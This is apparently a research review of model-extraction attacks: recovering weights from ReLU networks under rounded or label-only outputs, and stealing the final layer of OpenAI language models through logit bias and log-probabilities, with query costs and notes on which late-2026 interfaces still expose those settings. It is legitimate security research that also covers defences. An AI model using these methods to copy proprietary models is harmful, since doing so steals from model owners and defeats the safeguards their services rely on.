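| 0.417 | 8.25 and 5.75 | 2.998 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 8.00 and 4.00 | 2 | 0.005 |

If s is the rounding step, each answer is off by at most s/2, so the difference between two answers is off by at most s, and the slope by at most s/(2R). Widening the window reduces this error, but at R = 1 the window includes the crease at x = 0.5, so the two points lie on different flat pieces. The attacker can detect this by querying the midpoint. If all three points were on one flat piece, the answer at the midpoint would be the average of the other two, 6.00, but it is 7.00.

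The attack starts with a small R and quadruples it until the two answers are at least 64 rounding steps apart, which limits the error in the slope to 1/64, or about 1.6%. It halves R if the midpoint reveals a crease. Where there isn't enough room for 64 steps, it accepts a gap of as few as four, which allows an error of up to 25%.

The attack compares these slopes at neighbouring points on random lines, because each change in slope may be a neuron's signature. It collects about 200 candidates, groups them by direction, and takes the median of each group to reduce the errors. It then tries combinations of neuron signs and keeps the one that best fits the answers, so the computing time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

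| Answers rounded to | 20 inputs, 10 neurons | 40 inputs, 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 32, 24 or 20 bits | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| 18 bits | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 bits | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 14 bits or fewer | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

According to the abstract, every run at 18 bits or more succeeded, but the results table shows a failure at 18 bits. The abstract also describes 18 bits as safe for the owner, while the discussion sets the limit at 16 bits, where one run in six succeeded.

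Noman and colleagues use a loose standard, counting a run as successful if the copy's average output error is less than half the average size of the outputs. The error was around 0.01% in the best runs with 32-bit answers and about 10% with 20-bit answers. When they varied the attack's settings at 18 bits, the error ranged from 2% to 30%. At the end, the attack also fits the output layer to the answers, which can partly compensate for wrong weights in the hidden layer, so these percentages don't show how many weights or signs it recovered correctly.

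The larger steps also require many more queries. On a network with 80 inputs, 40 hidden neurons and about 3,300 parameters, a single run at 32 bits used 7.7 million queries, or roughly 2,300 per parameter, and the copy's error was 12%. At 18 bits, the attack used 12.2 million queries, or roughly 3,700 per parameter, and the error was 35%. At 16 bits, it used 31.5 million queries and the error was 68%. The 2020 attack, which received exact answers, used about 30 queries per parameter on a much larger network.

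### What rounding cannot prevent

Noman and colleagues attribute the failure at 16 bits to the size of the flat pieces. The window has to be wide enough to cover many rounding steps, but narrow enough to avoid creases. One of their results doesn't fit this explanation. In a single run on a network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons, the copy's error was between 11% and 12% at 32, 16 and 8 bits, although they write in their discussion that neither attack succeeds at 8. More neurons should create smaller pieces and make the attack fail earlier. The error hardly changed with rounding, so it probably had another cause, but one run isn't enough to identify it.

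The limit of 16 to 18 bits also applies only to this attack. An attacker willing to make more queries could use bisection to find the exact inputs where the rounded answer changes. In the example, the answer changes from 6.99 to 7.00 at x = −1/600, and from 7.00 to 7.01 at x = 1/600, where f is exactly 7.005. These points are 1/300 apart, and dividing the rounding step of 0.01 by this distance gives the slope, 3. About 40 queries would determine the slope to within 0.00001, whereas the two-query estimate with R = 0.417 can be off by 0.012. Noman and colleagues describe these jumps, but their slope formula doesn't use the exact positions.

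With bisection, each additional bit of precision takes about one more query, as it does with labels. An attacker can always turn a rounded answer into a yes/no label by checking whether it exceeds some value. Since label-only attacks can recover small networks, rounding means extraction takes more queries but doesn't rule it out. Rounding up or down at random would add noise, which the attacker could average out by using about four times as many queries for each additional bit. Noman and colleagues suggest combining rounding with limits on the number of queries, because the adapted attack needs so many.

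Rounding is also a weak defence against attackers who train a substitute model to imitate the original's answers. *DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025) describes truncating the probabilities as ineffective against the best of these attacks. A substitute learns from the approximate size of each answer, so it doesn't need differences as small as 10^−11.

### Neuron signs from 16-bit weights

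Attackers need much less precision in the weights they have recovered. Foerster and colleagues stored these weights in 64, 32 or 16 bits before running the neuron wiggle, while the target network continued to compute in 64 bits. The accuracy of the neuron signs hardly changed.

A 16-bit floating-point number has about 11 significant bits, so rounding changes a typical weight by at most 0.05%. The wiggle uses the recovered weights only to decide where to start and in which direction to step. A slightly wrong direction still moves the target neuron's total almost as far as the best direction would. The attacker finds the sign by comparing two changes in the output, which it still receives at full precision.

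Coarser weights make the attack waste some critical points. The steps to either side of a point are so small that the neuron may stay in the same state on both sides if the starting point is imprecise. The program discards a point if the two output changes differ by no more than 10^−13. The paper is inconsistent about how much this affects performance. The main text reports that 16-bit weights performed almost identically to 64-bit ones, and most stably when the signatures were imprecise, but the appendix reports that 16-bit weights needed more queries and time, and that 32-bit weights were faster than 64-bit ones.

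An attacker can therefore skip the refinement step. Foerster and colleagues report a speed-up of 1.36 to 6.63 times over the older attack, but this includes their other improvements. Based on the times they list, skipping refinement alone makes their version about 1.35 to 5.3 times as fast. The saving can be larger on trained networks. In an eight-neuron layer trained on MNIST, refinement took 33 times as long as recovering the signatures.

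However, storing fewer bits of each weight doesn't reduce the number of queries needed. Even without refinement, the signatures have errors of only 10^−8 to 10^−10, which corresponds to about 27 to 33 bits. An attacker who keeps 11 significant bits of each weight has therefore already measured more than twice as many.

### A border search 100 times finer

Chen and colleagues tested how many more queries an attacker needs to measure more precisely when only labels are available. Their target had 2,048 inputs, four hidden neurons and random weights. They ran the attack twice, locating the border to within 10^−12 in one run and 10^−14 in the other. The finer search raised the number of queries by 14%, from 2^23.32 (about 10.5 million) to 2^23.51 (about 11.9 million). It reduced the largest error in any parameter from 2^−10.44 to 2^−17.75, a gain of about seven bits of precision.

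The increase is small because bisection already needs 40 halvings to reach a precision of 10^−12, and only about 6.6 more make it 100 times more precise. On ten networks that Chen and colleagues trained to distinguish pairs of MNIST or CIFAR-10 classes, the same change took 16% to 23% more queries and gained 2.6 to 10 bits.

An attacker who accepts fewer correct digits saves relatively few queries. In the network with 2,048 inputs, the coarser search measured the border to 40 bits, but the worst parameter was correct to only about ten. The finer search measured the border to 47 bits, and the worst parameter was correct to about 18. Both lost around 29 bits, probably because the attack takes small steps to avoid switching a neuron, which makes errors in position large relative to the step. If the loss stayed the same, an attacker who wanted only the first few bits would still need more than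 30 halvings per measurement, which would save only about a third of the queries used by the finer search.

The coarser search produced a working copy that agreed with this network on 99.98% of a million random inputs. The finer search raised the agreement to 100%.

### Why a coarse layer spoils the next

Errors matter more in deeper networks. An error in the first layer's recovered weights carries over into the equations for the second layer, and solving those equations can make it much larger.

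Suppose a neuron in the second layer multiplies A by 2 and B by 1. One small move of the input raises A and B by 1 each, so the neuron's total rises by 3. Another raises A by 1 and B by 1.1, so the total rises by 3.1. The second move raises B by 0.1 more than the first and the total by 0.1 more, so B's weight is 1 and A's is 2.

Now suppose that coarse first-layer weights lead the attacker to calculate a rise of 1.05 for B instead of 1.1. The subtraction then gives 0.05 times B's weight as 0.1, so B's weight appears to be 2 and A's appears to be 1. An error of 5% has doubled one weight and halved the other. If the attacker calculates 0.95, an error of 14%, B's weight appears to be −2 and A's appears to be 5, so B's sign is reversed. The errors grow this much because the two moves are so similar, and the attacker has to calculate B's weight from the small difference between them. If the second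 move had raised only B, an error of 5% in the rise would have caused an error of about 5% in B's weight.

Foerster and colleagues measured how the precision of earlier layers affects the next layer's signatures in an MNIST network. The signatures had errors between 10^−7 and 10^−9 when the earlier layers were at 64-bit precision, and errors about ten times larger at 32-bit precision. The lower precision is still enough to continue the extraction, but the loss may build up from layer to layer. Foerster and colleagues suggest starting on the next layer straight away and refining the earlier one in parallel.

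*Navigating the Deep* describes two ways to limit this growth. The unknown scaling factors of neurons can differ widely, which makes the equations more sensitive to error. Rescaling the equations before solving them made the weights in the third layer of one network about ten times more precise, and the share of critical points that the attack could match rose from 88.9% to 96.2%.

The other remedy is to leave out critical points where the output bends only slightly. In the example, the attacker located a bend at x = 0.5 by extending the lines 3x + 7 and −x + 9. Measuring the first slope as 3.01 instead of 3 moves this point by only 0.00125. If the second line were 2.96x + 7.02, which also meets the first at 0.5, the same error would move the point by 0.1. Leaving out these points made the extracted first layer of an MNIST network three times more precise.

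These remedies weren't enough for a larger network. In a black-box run on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, the attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it found only 12 of the 16 signatures, at low precision. When given the exact weights of all earlier layers, the same method recovered at least 93% of the weights that affect the output in each deeper layer, including the eighth. *Navigating the Deep* names floating-point error as the main limit on the complete attack, though missing weights in the earlier layers also contributed to the failure.

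### A bound on the error

Biswas and colleagues prove how far such errors can turn a neuron's recovered weights away from their true direction in a label-only attack. Near a dual point, the attacker can find small moves that keep the neuron's total at zero. Expressed as changes in the target layer's inputs, these moves are perpendicular to the neuron's weights. Enough different moves leave only one possible direction for the weights. The attacker lists the moves as the rows of a matrix and chooses the direction closest to perpendicular to all of them.

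The recovered direction then differs from the true one by an angle θ, with

sin θ ≤ 2ε/δ.

Here ε is a limit on the combined error in the rows from measuring the moves and calculating what the earlier layers do to them. The quantity δ measures how firmly the true rows determine the direction. It is the smallest nonzero singular value of the true matrix, which is the minimum length of the matrix's product with a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the weights.

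The true rows give zero for the true direction, so the measured rows give at most ε. The attacker chooses the direction that gives the smallest result on the measured rows, so its result is also at most ε on those rows and at most 2ε on the true rows. If the chosen direction is at angle θ from the true one, it gives at least δ × sin θ on the true rows, so δ × sin θ can't exceed 2ε.

With 100 rows, each off by 0.001, ε is 0.01. If δ is 1, the sine is at most 0.02 and the angle at most about 1.1 degrees. If δ is 0.05, the sine can reach 0.4 and the angle about 24 degrees, although the measurements are just as precise.

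For a neuron whose weights all have the same size, this also limits the number of wrong weight signs. If a share q of the signs is wrong, the squared cosine of the angle is at most 1 − q, so q can't exceed the squared sine. For 256 weights, δ = 1 rules out any wrong signs once the attacker knows the neuron sign. With δ = 0.05, up to 16% of the signs, or 40, could be wrong. The signs of small weights are less certain because a smaller error can reverse them.

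The bound describes the worst case, and an attacker can't look up the quantities it depends on. They can replace δ with the corresponding measured value minus ε, but they still need a justified limit on ε. They also need to know that the true rows leave only one possible direction. Biswas and colleagues point out that a clear-looking result in the measured matrix proves neither the limit on ε nor that only one direction is possible.

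### Networks whose own numbers are coarse

Many owners store networks at low precision to save memory and computing time. Khaled and colleagues describe how this process, called quantization, converts both weights and activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) to small whole numbers, for example of eight bits. Quantizing the weights has very different consequences for an attacker than quantizing the activations.

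If only the weights are coarse, the output still consists of flat pieces, so every step of the attack should still work. The students' test supports this down to 16 bits, but they don't explain why the attack failed at 8. Rounding may have turned small weights into exact zeros. The 2020 attack divides by one of a neuron's weights, which fails if that weight is zero. The refinement step of Foerster and colleagues also rejects any solution with a value below 10^−5, so it could reject correct ones. An attacker could probably fix both problems by changing the programs.

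Coarse weights could even help the attacker. Suppose the attacker knows that all weights are whole numbers from −3 to 3 and has measured the ratios 1 : 0.334 : −0.666. Multiplying by 3 gives 3, 1.002 and −1.998, so the weights must be in the ratio 3 : 1 : −2. Rounding to these values removes the measurement error, so none of it carries over into the next layer. Noman and colleagues didn't test this correction.

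Coarse activations are a greater obstacle. The output stays constant under tiny changes to the input, then jumps when an activation reaches its next level. Methods that measure slopes over tiny distances therefore fail, as they do with rounded answers. Larger steps might still work if the levels are closely spaced, but the jumps come from many neurons and differ in size, so the error bound for rounded outputs no longer applies.

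In the extreme case, each activation has only two values. Suppose A and B in the example output 1 when their totals are positive and 0 otherwise. Then f is 1 where both are off, 4 where only A is on, −1 where only B is on, and 2 where both are on. There are no slopes to measure, so the usual signature step, the system of equations and the neuron wiggle all fail. But the creases are now easy to see because f jumps there. Along y = 1, f jumps from 4 to 2 at x = 0.5, and along y = 2, at x = 1. These two points determine B's crease, y = 2x, and therefore its signature. The jump of −2 is B's outgoing weight. Finding each point takes bisection, so the attacker again needs about one query per bit.

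The neuron sign no longer matters in such a network. Reversing B's weights swaps its outputs of 0 and 1, but changing its outgoing weight from −2 to 2 and the output bias from 1 to −1 restores f everywhere except exactly on the crease.

The signs of first-layer weights, however, become easy to find. At a point just on the side of a neuron's crease where the neuron is off, the attacker can test each input as in a linear classifier, using at most two queries per weight and without measuring the weight's size. If the owner allows only weights of +1 and −1, one query per weight is enough, and the signs fully determine the weights.

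The argument doesn't extend to deeper layers, because their inputs are only zeros and ones, so the attacker can't adjust them gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that finding the signs of the weights can be intractable for a linear classifier with binary inputs.

Few experiments have tested any of this. Chen and colleagues, Foerster and colleagues and *Navigating the Deep* all assume a target that computes in 64 bits. Khaled and colleagues wrote in 2025 that extraction from quantized networks was little studied, and their own experiments were on substitute models, not on recovering weights.

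DivQAT, a defence by Khaled and colleagues, changes how the owner trains a quantized image classifier. Besides the usual reward for correct answers, it rewards probabilities that differ from those of the original full-precision network, so that a copy trained on the classifier's answers learns from distorted ones. The researchers report that this makes the classifier harder to copy and doesn't reduce its accuracy. It wouldn't by itself stop an attack that recovers the weights, because the distortion is part of the quantized network's weights and an exact copy would reproduce it.

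## Tests on deployed language-model services: paying per bit of an output

The attacks described so far worked on small networks that the researchers ran themselves. They don't work on commercial language models, which are far larger, take text as input instead of adjustable numbers, and return answers of limited precision. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered part of several models that OpenAI was selling access to. They attacked only the last layer, which in these models is a plain matrix multiplication.

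### Many scores from a few numbers

A language model reads a text and gives a score, or logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the model calculates all their logits from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state. The length of this list, h, is called the model's width and is typically a few thousand. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row per token and one column per number in the hidden state.

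Here is a toy model with five tokens and a width of 2. The attacker sees only the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W | Logits, hidden state (1, 2) | Logits, hidden state (3, 1) | Logits, hidden state (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| b | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| c | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| d | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| e | −1, 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

In every row, the third answer is twice the first plus the second. Any further answer would also be a combination of the first two, because each is a mixture of the two columns of W. The five logits therefore vary in only two independent ways. The number of independent answers, called the rank, cannot exceed the width h. It equals the width if the prompts produce varied enough hidden states and no column of W is a combination of the others. An attacker can therefore find the width by sending somewhat more than h prompts and counting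 the independent answers.

Rounding errors complicate the count. If the toy service rounded its logits to the nearest 5, token b would score 0, 0 and 5, and the third answer would no longer be a combination of the others. The attacker therefore calculates the singular values of the table of answers, which measure how much the answers vary along each independent direction. The first h values are large and the rest, which come only from rounding, are much smaller, so the attacker finds the width h by counting the values before the sharp drop.

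Carlini and colleagues tested six open models, whose widths are public, and came within one of the true width on five. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, has a width of 768 but appeared to have 757. At its default precision the model effectively used only 757 directions, and the other 11 showed up faintly in 64-bit arithmetic. Storing the weights coarsely doesn't hide the width. Llama-7B gave the same result after the same number of queries with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights.

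### A matrix whose signs mean nothing

The first two answers in the toy example already contain the last layer in scrambled form. Placed side by side, they form a matrix of the same shape as W, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (0, 5) and (5, 0). This matrix is W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix that the attacker doesn't know. It has no negative entries, although W has two. For example, token e's weights of −1 and 3 have become 5 and 0.

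Further answers of this kind don't help, because a model with the attacker's matrix as its last layer, and with hidden states altered to match, would return the same logits for every prompt. The unknown map mixes the columns, so it can change the sign of any entry, whereas rescaling a ReLU neuron preserves the signs of its weights.

OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and a vocabulary of about 101,000 tokens, so W has 156 million entries and the unknown map has 2.4 million, or 1.5% as many. But without the map, the attacker can't determine the sign of any entry in W.

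Most language models rescale every hidden state to the same length just before the last layer, which narrows the map down. The hidden states then lie on a sphere, and the logits on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. An attacker who works out the ellipsoid's exact shape knows W up to a rotation or reflection. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that outputs can't reveal the rest because rotating the hidden states and turning W to match changes no logit. Carlini and colleagues prove that the earlier layers of a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, can absorb such a rotation.

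Even a rotation makes the signs of individual weights meaningless. In the toy example, a quarter turn changes token d's weights from (2, −1) to (1, 2), and a half turn reverses every sign in the matrix. An attack that aims only at these signs therefore cannot succeed here, however many queries it makes. Rotation does preserve the dot product of two tokens' rows, including its sign. For d and e the dot product is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 3 = −5, so the two rows point in broadly opposite directions. However, the attacker needs the ellipsoid before it can learn this sign.

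*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that recovering a model's ellipsoid is expensive. For babbage-002, the attacker would need about 1.2 million answers, which cost $1,056 in September 2025. For gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming a width of 4,650, the attacker would need 10.8 million answers, costing about $150,000. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolate from ellipsoids with at most 256 dimensions to estimate thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, though they caution that this figure is only meant to give intuition. They did recover the ellipsoid of a model with a width of 64.

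Owners often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and knowing this might reduce the cost of finding the right map. Carlini and colleagues point out that almost every wrong map would turn W into a matrix containing values that aren't permitted at that precision. Finding the right map this way is NP-hard in general, although particular cases may be easier. If the permitted values are symmetric around zero, even a successful search would leave h sign bits undetermined, one per column of W, because reversing every sign in a column, along with the sign of the matching hidden number, gives the same logits and weights that are still permitted.

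### What each bit of a logit costs

Services don't return all their logits. When Carlini and colleagues began their work, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a chosen number, the logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens, for example to keep a model from using certain words. An attacker can use the bias to push unlikely tokens into the top five and read their log-probabilities. If the service returns only the chosen token, the attacker can vary the biases and record which token is returned each time.

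Carlini and colleagues compared six methods. The last column divides the queries per logit by the bits of precision.

| Method | What the service returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens at a time, against a reference token | top five log-probabilities | 23.0 | 0.25 | 0.011 |
| Five tokens at a time | top five log-probabilities | 11.5 | 0.64 | 0.056 |
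| One token at a time, with a restricted bias | top log-probability | 6.1 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Bisection, one token at a time | chosen token only | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| Many tokens at once | chosen token only | 15.7 | 5.4 | 0.34 |
| Many tokens at once, with evenly balanced biases | chosen token only | 18.0 | 3.7 | 0.21 |

The most precise method also uses the fewest queries, so these rows don't show an attacker saving queries by accepting fewer bits. With the top five log-probabilities, one query gives four logits, each to 23 bits. Someone who needed only six bits would send the same queries and discard the other 17, just as finding a sign in a linear model with exact outputs takes as many queries as finding the whole number. The five-token method should be more efficient still, but it is numerically unstable, so it loses half the digits and has to repeat queries.

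Precision has a price only when the service hides the log-probabilities. Each answer is then one of about 300 tokens and carries at most log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. If the logits are spread evenly over a range of 100, recovering one to p binary places takes at least

(log₂ 100 + p) / log₂ 300 ≈ 0.81 + 0.12p

queries. That gives 3.0 queries for 18 bits and 1.5 for six, so giving up two thirds of the bits only halves the minimum. The attacker spends the first 6.6 bits on finding roughly where in the range the logit lies, and has to do that for a coarse answer too.

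The best method without log-probabilities took 3.7 queries for 18 bits, about a quarter more than the minimum, while the 2020 attack on ReLU networks needed 59 times its minimum. The first method comes closer because the attacker can set the biases so that every token is about equally likely to be chosen, which makes each answer nearly as informative as possible. Real logits tend to cluster, so an attack that exploited this might need fewer queries than the formula gives.

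Measuring the precision requires the true logits, so the researchers presumably made this comparison on a model they could inspect, querying it through an imitation of the interface. On OpenAI's service, they used only the four-token method.

### Results on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of the width | Error in the last layer | Cost of the last layer |
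|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. According to the paper's text, both attacks worked on all five models, but its table shows that the researchers extracted the whole last layer only from ada and babbage. They skipped the other three to protect the weights, and later deleted the data from the attack.

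An attacker who recovers only the model's width, h, saves between 75% and 90% of the cost, because each prompt requires the logits of slightly more than h tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

The errors are root-mean-square differences between the recovered and true weights, measured after the researchers used the true weights to find the best-fitting linear map. In the open models they tested, a randomly initialized matrix would be off by about 0.02. If OpenAI's weights are of similar size, the attack's error was 29 to 40 times smaller, or roughly five correct bits per weight. The logits used in the attack were probably much more precise. Some of that precision may have been lost because OpenAI's service could return slightly different answers to the same query.

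That inconsistency turned up in Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, which reports an independent discovery of the same weakness. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and corrupted answers can only make a model look wider. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they suggested a similar number for gpt-3.5-turbo, or more if only part of the model is active at a time. Outsiders can't check the guess against the figure OpenAI confirmed, because that figure is secret.

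They also found that once the attacker has h independent answers, only h logits of each new answer are needed to calculate the rest. In the toy example, scores of 5 for both tokens a and b are enough to show that the new answer is twice the first plus the second, which gives the remaining scores of 10, 5 and 10.

Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to continue to the layer below, because the model is no longer linear there. Khilar argues that the outputs may not contain the missing weights. In a toy model of width 64, he changed 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix of the layer below without affecting any output. But he had designed the model so that only 8 of 64 possible directions reached that matrix, which is why 87.5% of its weights didn't matter. In a real model the share could be much smaller.

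### What the companies changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from influencing the log-probabilities it returns, which rules out the three methods in the comparison that need the fewest queries. An attacker can still use the methods that use only the chosen token. Extracting the last layer of babbage-002 requires 156 million logits, which takes 39 million queries at 0.25 queries per logit and 576 million at 3.7.

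Simple bisection would be slower still. Finlayson and colleagues estimate 800,000 queries for a full output of 100,000 tokens at a precision of one millionth, but they appear to have counted decimal digits instead of halvings. Narrowing a range of 100 to that precision by repeated halving takes about 27 queries per token, or 2.7 million in total. With the shortcut for later outputs, a model of width 4,096 would need about 109,000 queries per output.

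Companies could also add noise to the logits. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) found that some obvious versions fail. Adding the same offsets to every answer barely changes the rank, and repeating a query about 40 times averages out noise that varies from query to query. They instead compute the noise from the hidden state with a secret key, so that repeating a prompt returns the same noise. Combined with a transformation that helps keep the most likely tokens in order, this withstood every attack they tried and kept the model's output quality high.

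An attacker can find the width from answers that are much too noisy for extracting the weights. In Khilar's toy model, the attack still found the correct width of 64 when the noise was as large as the logits. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, from 0.000003 at the lowest level to 0.036 at the highest.

### What the interfaces expose in late 2026

In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that offered log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), OpenAI's interface still accepted a logit bias and returned the log-probability of the most likely token, which is enough to find any other token's log-probability by bisection. In July 2026, Boyle and colleagues wrote that the queries used in the original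 attack no longer work on major models, but that the slower bisection search is still possible.

Whether the method works on a given model depends on the settings that the model accepts. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, notes that these settings differ between models, especially for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports receiving them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. The independent developer notes *openai chat completions* list both log-probabilities and logit bias as unavailable on reasoning models up to GPT-5.2, which doesn't quite match that user's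 experience.

A reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* states that log-probabilities aren't available for Gemini models through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. This doesn't establish what Google's native interface returns.

The logit bias matters more to an attacker than the log-probabilities. Without it, a service returns log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, which change with the prompt, and the attack needs them for the same set of more than h tokens every time. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method for recovering full outputs from such a service, although Carlini and colleagues suspect that other settings, such as the one that controls randomness, could reveal the same information. The cheap attack of 2024 therefore appears to no longer work on the major services, and the slow one still works only on models that accept a logit bias.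 If the developers' notes are right, the GPT-5 reasoning models do not accept one.

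## What a network reduced to signs or a few bits can still do

Extracting only signs or rough values is worthwhile only if the resulting network is still useful. None of the query attacks described so far extracts only the weight signs of a deep network, so the evidence comes from compression research, where owners who know every weight exactly discard information to save memory.

Unlike an attacker, these owners can choose which bits to keep, fit correction factors to the true weights and check the result layer by layer. An attacker with the same number of bits per weight should therefore expect at least as much damage, unless they retrain the network.

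### How much a sign leaves out

The weights in a trained layer often roughly follow a bell curve around zero, with many small weights and few large ones. Let σ be their standard deviation. An attacker who knows only the signs can replace each positive weight with a and each negative one with −a, where a is a common scale for the layer. The error in a weight w is then the difference between its size |w| and a, and the average squared error is

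σ² − 2a × (average of |w|) + a².

The mean squared error is smallest when a equals the average size of the weights, which for a bell curve is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The error is then σ² × (1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.36σ², or 36% of the weights' mean squared size.

The signs also point in a different direction from the weights. The cosine of the angle between the two lists is the average size divided by σ, which is again about 0.80, so the angle is about 37 degrees. Changing the scale a can't reduce the angle, because it multiplies every sign by the same number and so leaves the direction unchanged. The loss is smaller when the weights have similar sizes. Neuron A from the first section has weights of 1 and 3, which become 2 and 2. The squared error is 1 + 1 = 2 out of 1 + 9 = 10, or 20%, and the angle is about 27 degrees.

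A neuron's crease turns by the same angle as its weights. If the inputs come evenly from all directions and the bias is zero, the neuron is in the wrong state, on instead of off or the reverse, for 37/180 or about 21% of inputs. Most of these mistakes occur where the neuron's total is close to zero, so they do less harm than random ones would. (For comparison, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, reduced image classifiers to guessing by reversing a random 20% of signs at every hidden layer, but those were the signs of activations, not of weights.)

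With more than one bit per weight, the code can record a weight's approximate size as well as its sign. If the weights follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, the best four values for a two-bit code are about ±0.45σ and ±1.51σ. The table gives the smallest possible errors when each weight is encoded separately.

| Bits per weight | Squared error left | Angle | Wrong on-off states | Correlation after eight layers |
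|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 37° | 21% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 12% | 20° | 11% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 11° | 6% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.9% | 6° | 3% | 0.96 |

The last column shows how errors build up over eight layers, as each layer receives inputs that are already wrong and adds its own error. In a simplified network with random weights and no ReLUs, each layer multiplies the correlation between the true and approximate outputs by the cosine of the angle. With one bit per weight, the cosine is 0.80 and the correlation falls to 0.16 after eight layers. With four bits, the cosine is 0.995 and the correlation stays at about 0.96.

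Real networks don't follow these numbers closely, because ReLUs change the correlation and trained weights are not random. Many modern networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so an inaccurate layer corrupts only part of the signal. But the table suggests that signs could be good enough for a shallow network and nearly useless for a deep one.

### Signs as a starting point for training

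Some experiments tested only whether signs are a good starting point for training, which is an easier test than whether they work without further training. Researchers trained a network, pruned it by removing its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their values from early in training, and trained it again. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues found that small convolutional networks (image classifiers that apply the same weights across the whole picture) retrained well as long as the remaining weights kept the signs of those early values, whatever their sizes.

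*The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) reports this result and shows that it doesn't carry over to deeper networks. The experiments mainly used ResNet-20, a 20-layer classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and combined the signs of the weights from one point in training with their sizes from another. With signs from step 500 and sizes from the random start, the pruned network did no better than if both had come from the random start. With sizes from step 500 and signs from the start, it did substantially better. By step 2,000 the two combinations were about equally good, but neither matched the network that took both from step 2,000.

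Signs can do far more when they are trained directly. In *Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks*, Ivan and Florian (2020) set the size of every weight at random, kept it fixed, and trained only the signs. A small MNIST network reached 98.1% accuracy, versus 98.0% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 87.9%, versus 90.5%. The method also worked when all the weights in a layer had the same size.

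These networks had no biases, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the weights' common size. Changing that size in such a ReLU network multiplies all the class scores by the same positive number, which leaves every label unchanged. However, an attacker usually faces an ordinary network, whose training adjusted signs and sizes together, so its signs may work badly without the original sizes.

### Removing the sizes from a finished network

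In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to tell two kinds of image apart, 100 times for each task. They then replaced every weight with +1 or −1, without retraining. Networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 7 stayed fairly accurate, but those that distinguish 7 and 9, which look much more alike, dropped to about the level of guessing. When the researchers repeated the test for every pair of digits, accuracy fell very little for 0 and 3 but dropped to around 50% for 1 and 7.

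They also shuffled the weights in seven ways. Three moved only the sizes and left every sign in place, and accuracy on the easy tasks stayed high. The other four also moved signs, and accuracy fell to chance. One of those four preserved how many positive and negative weights each neuron had, so accuracy depends on which particular weights are positive.

Preserving the signs is enough to maintain high accuracy only on the easy tasks, although the abstract states this conclusion without that limit. On hard tasks, accuracy also depends on which weights are large. The pairs of digits that lost the most accuracy when the researchers removed the weights' sizes also lost the most when they shuffled the sizes, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A badly chosen scale can't be the main reason for these losses, because shuffling keeps all the original sizes and only changes which weights have them.

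Much of the harm from keeping only the signs comes from the smallest weights, because a weight of 0.01 then has the same influence as one of 0.5. When Jankowski and colleagues deleted the smallest weights first, the signs-only networks improved. On the hard task, accuracy rose abruptly once they had deleted a certain share of the weights, and at some shares the signs-only network was more accurate than the one whose remaining weights kept their true sizes.

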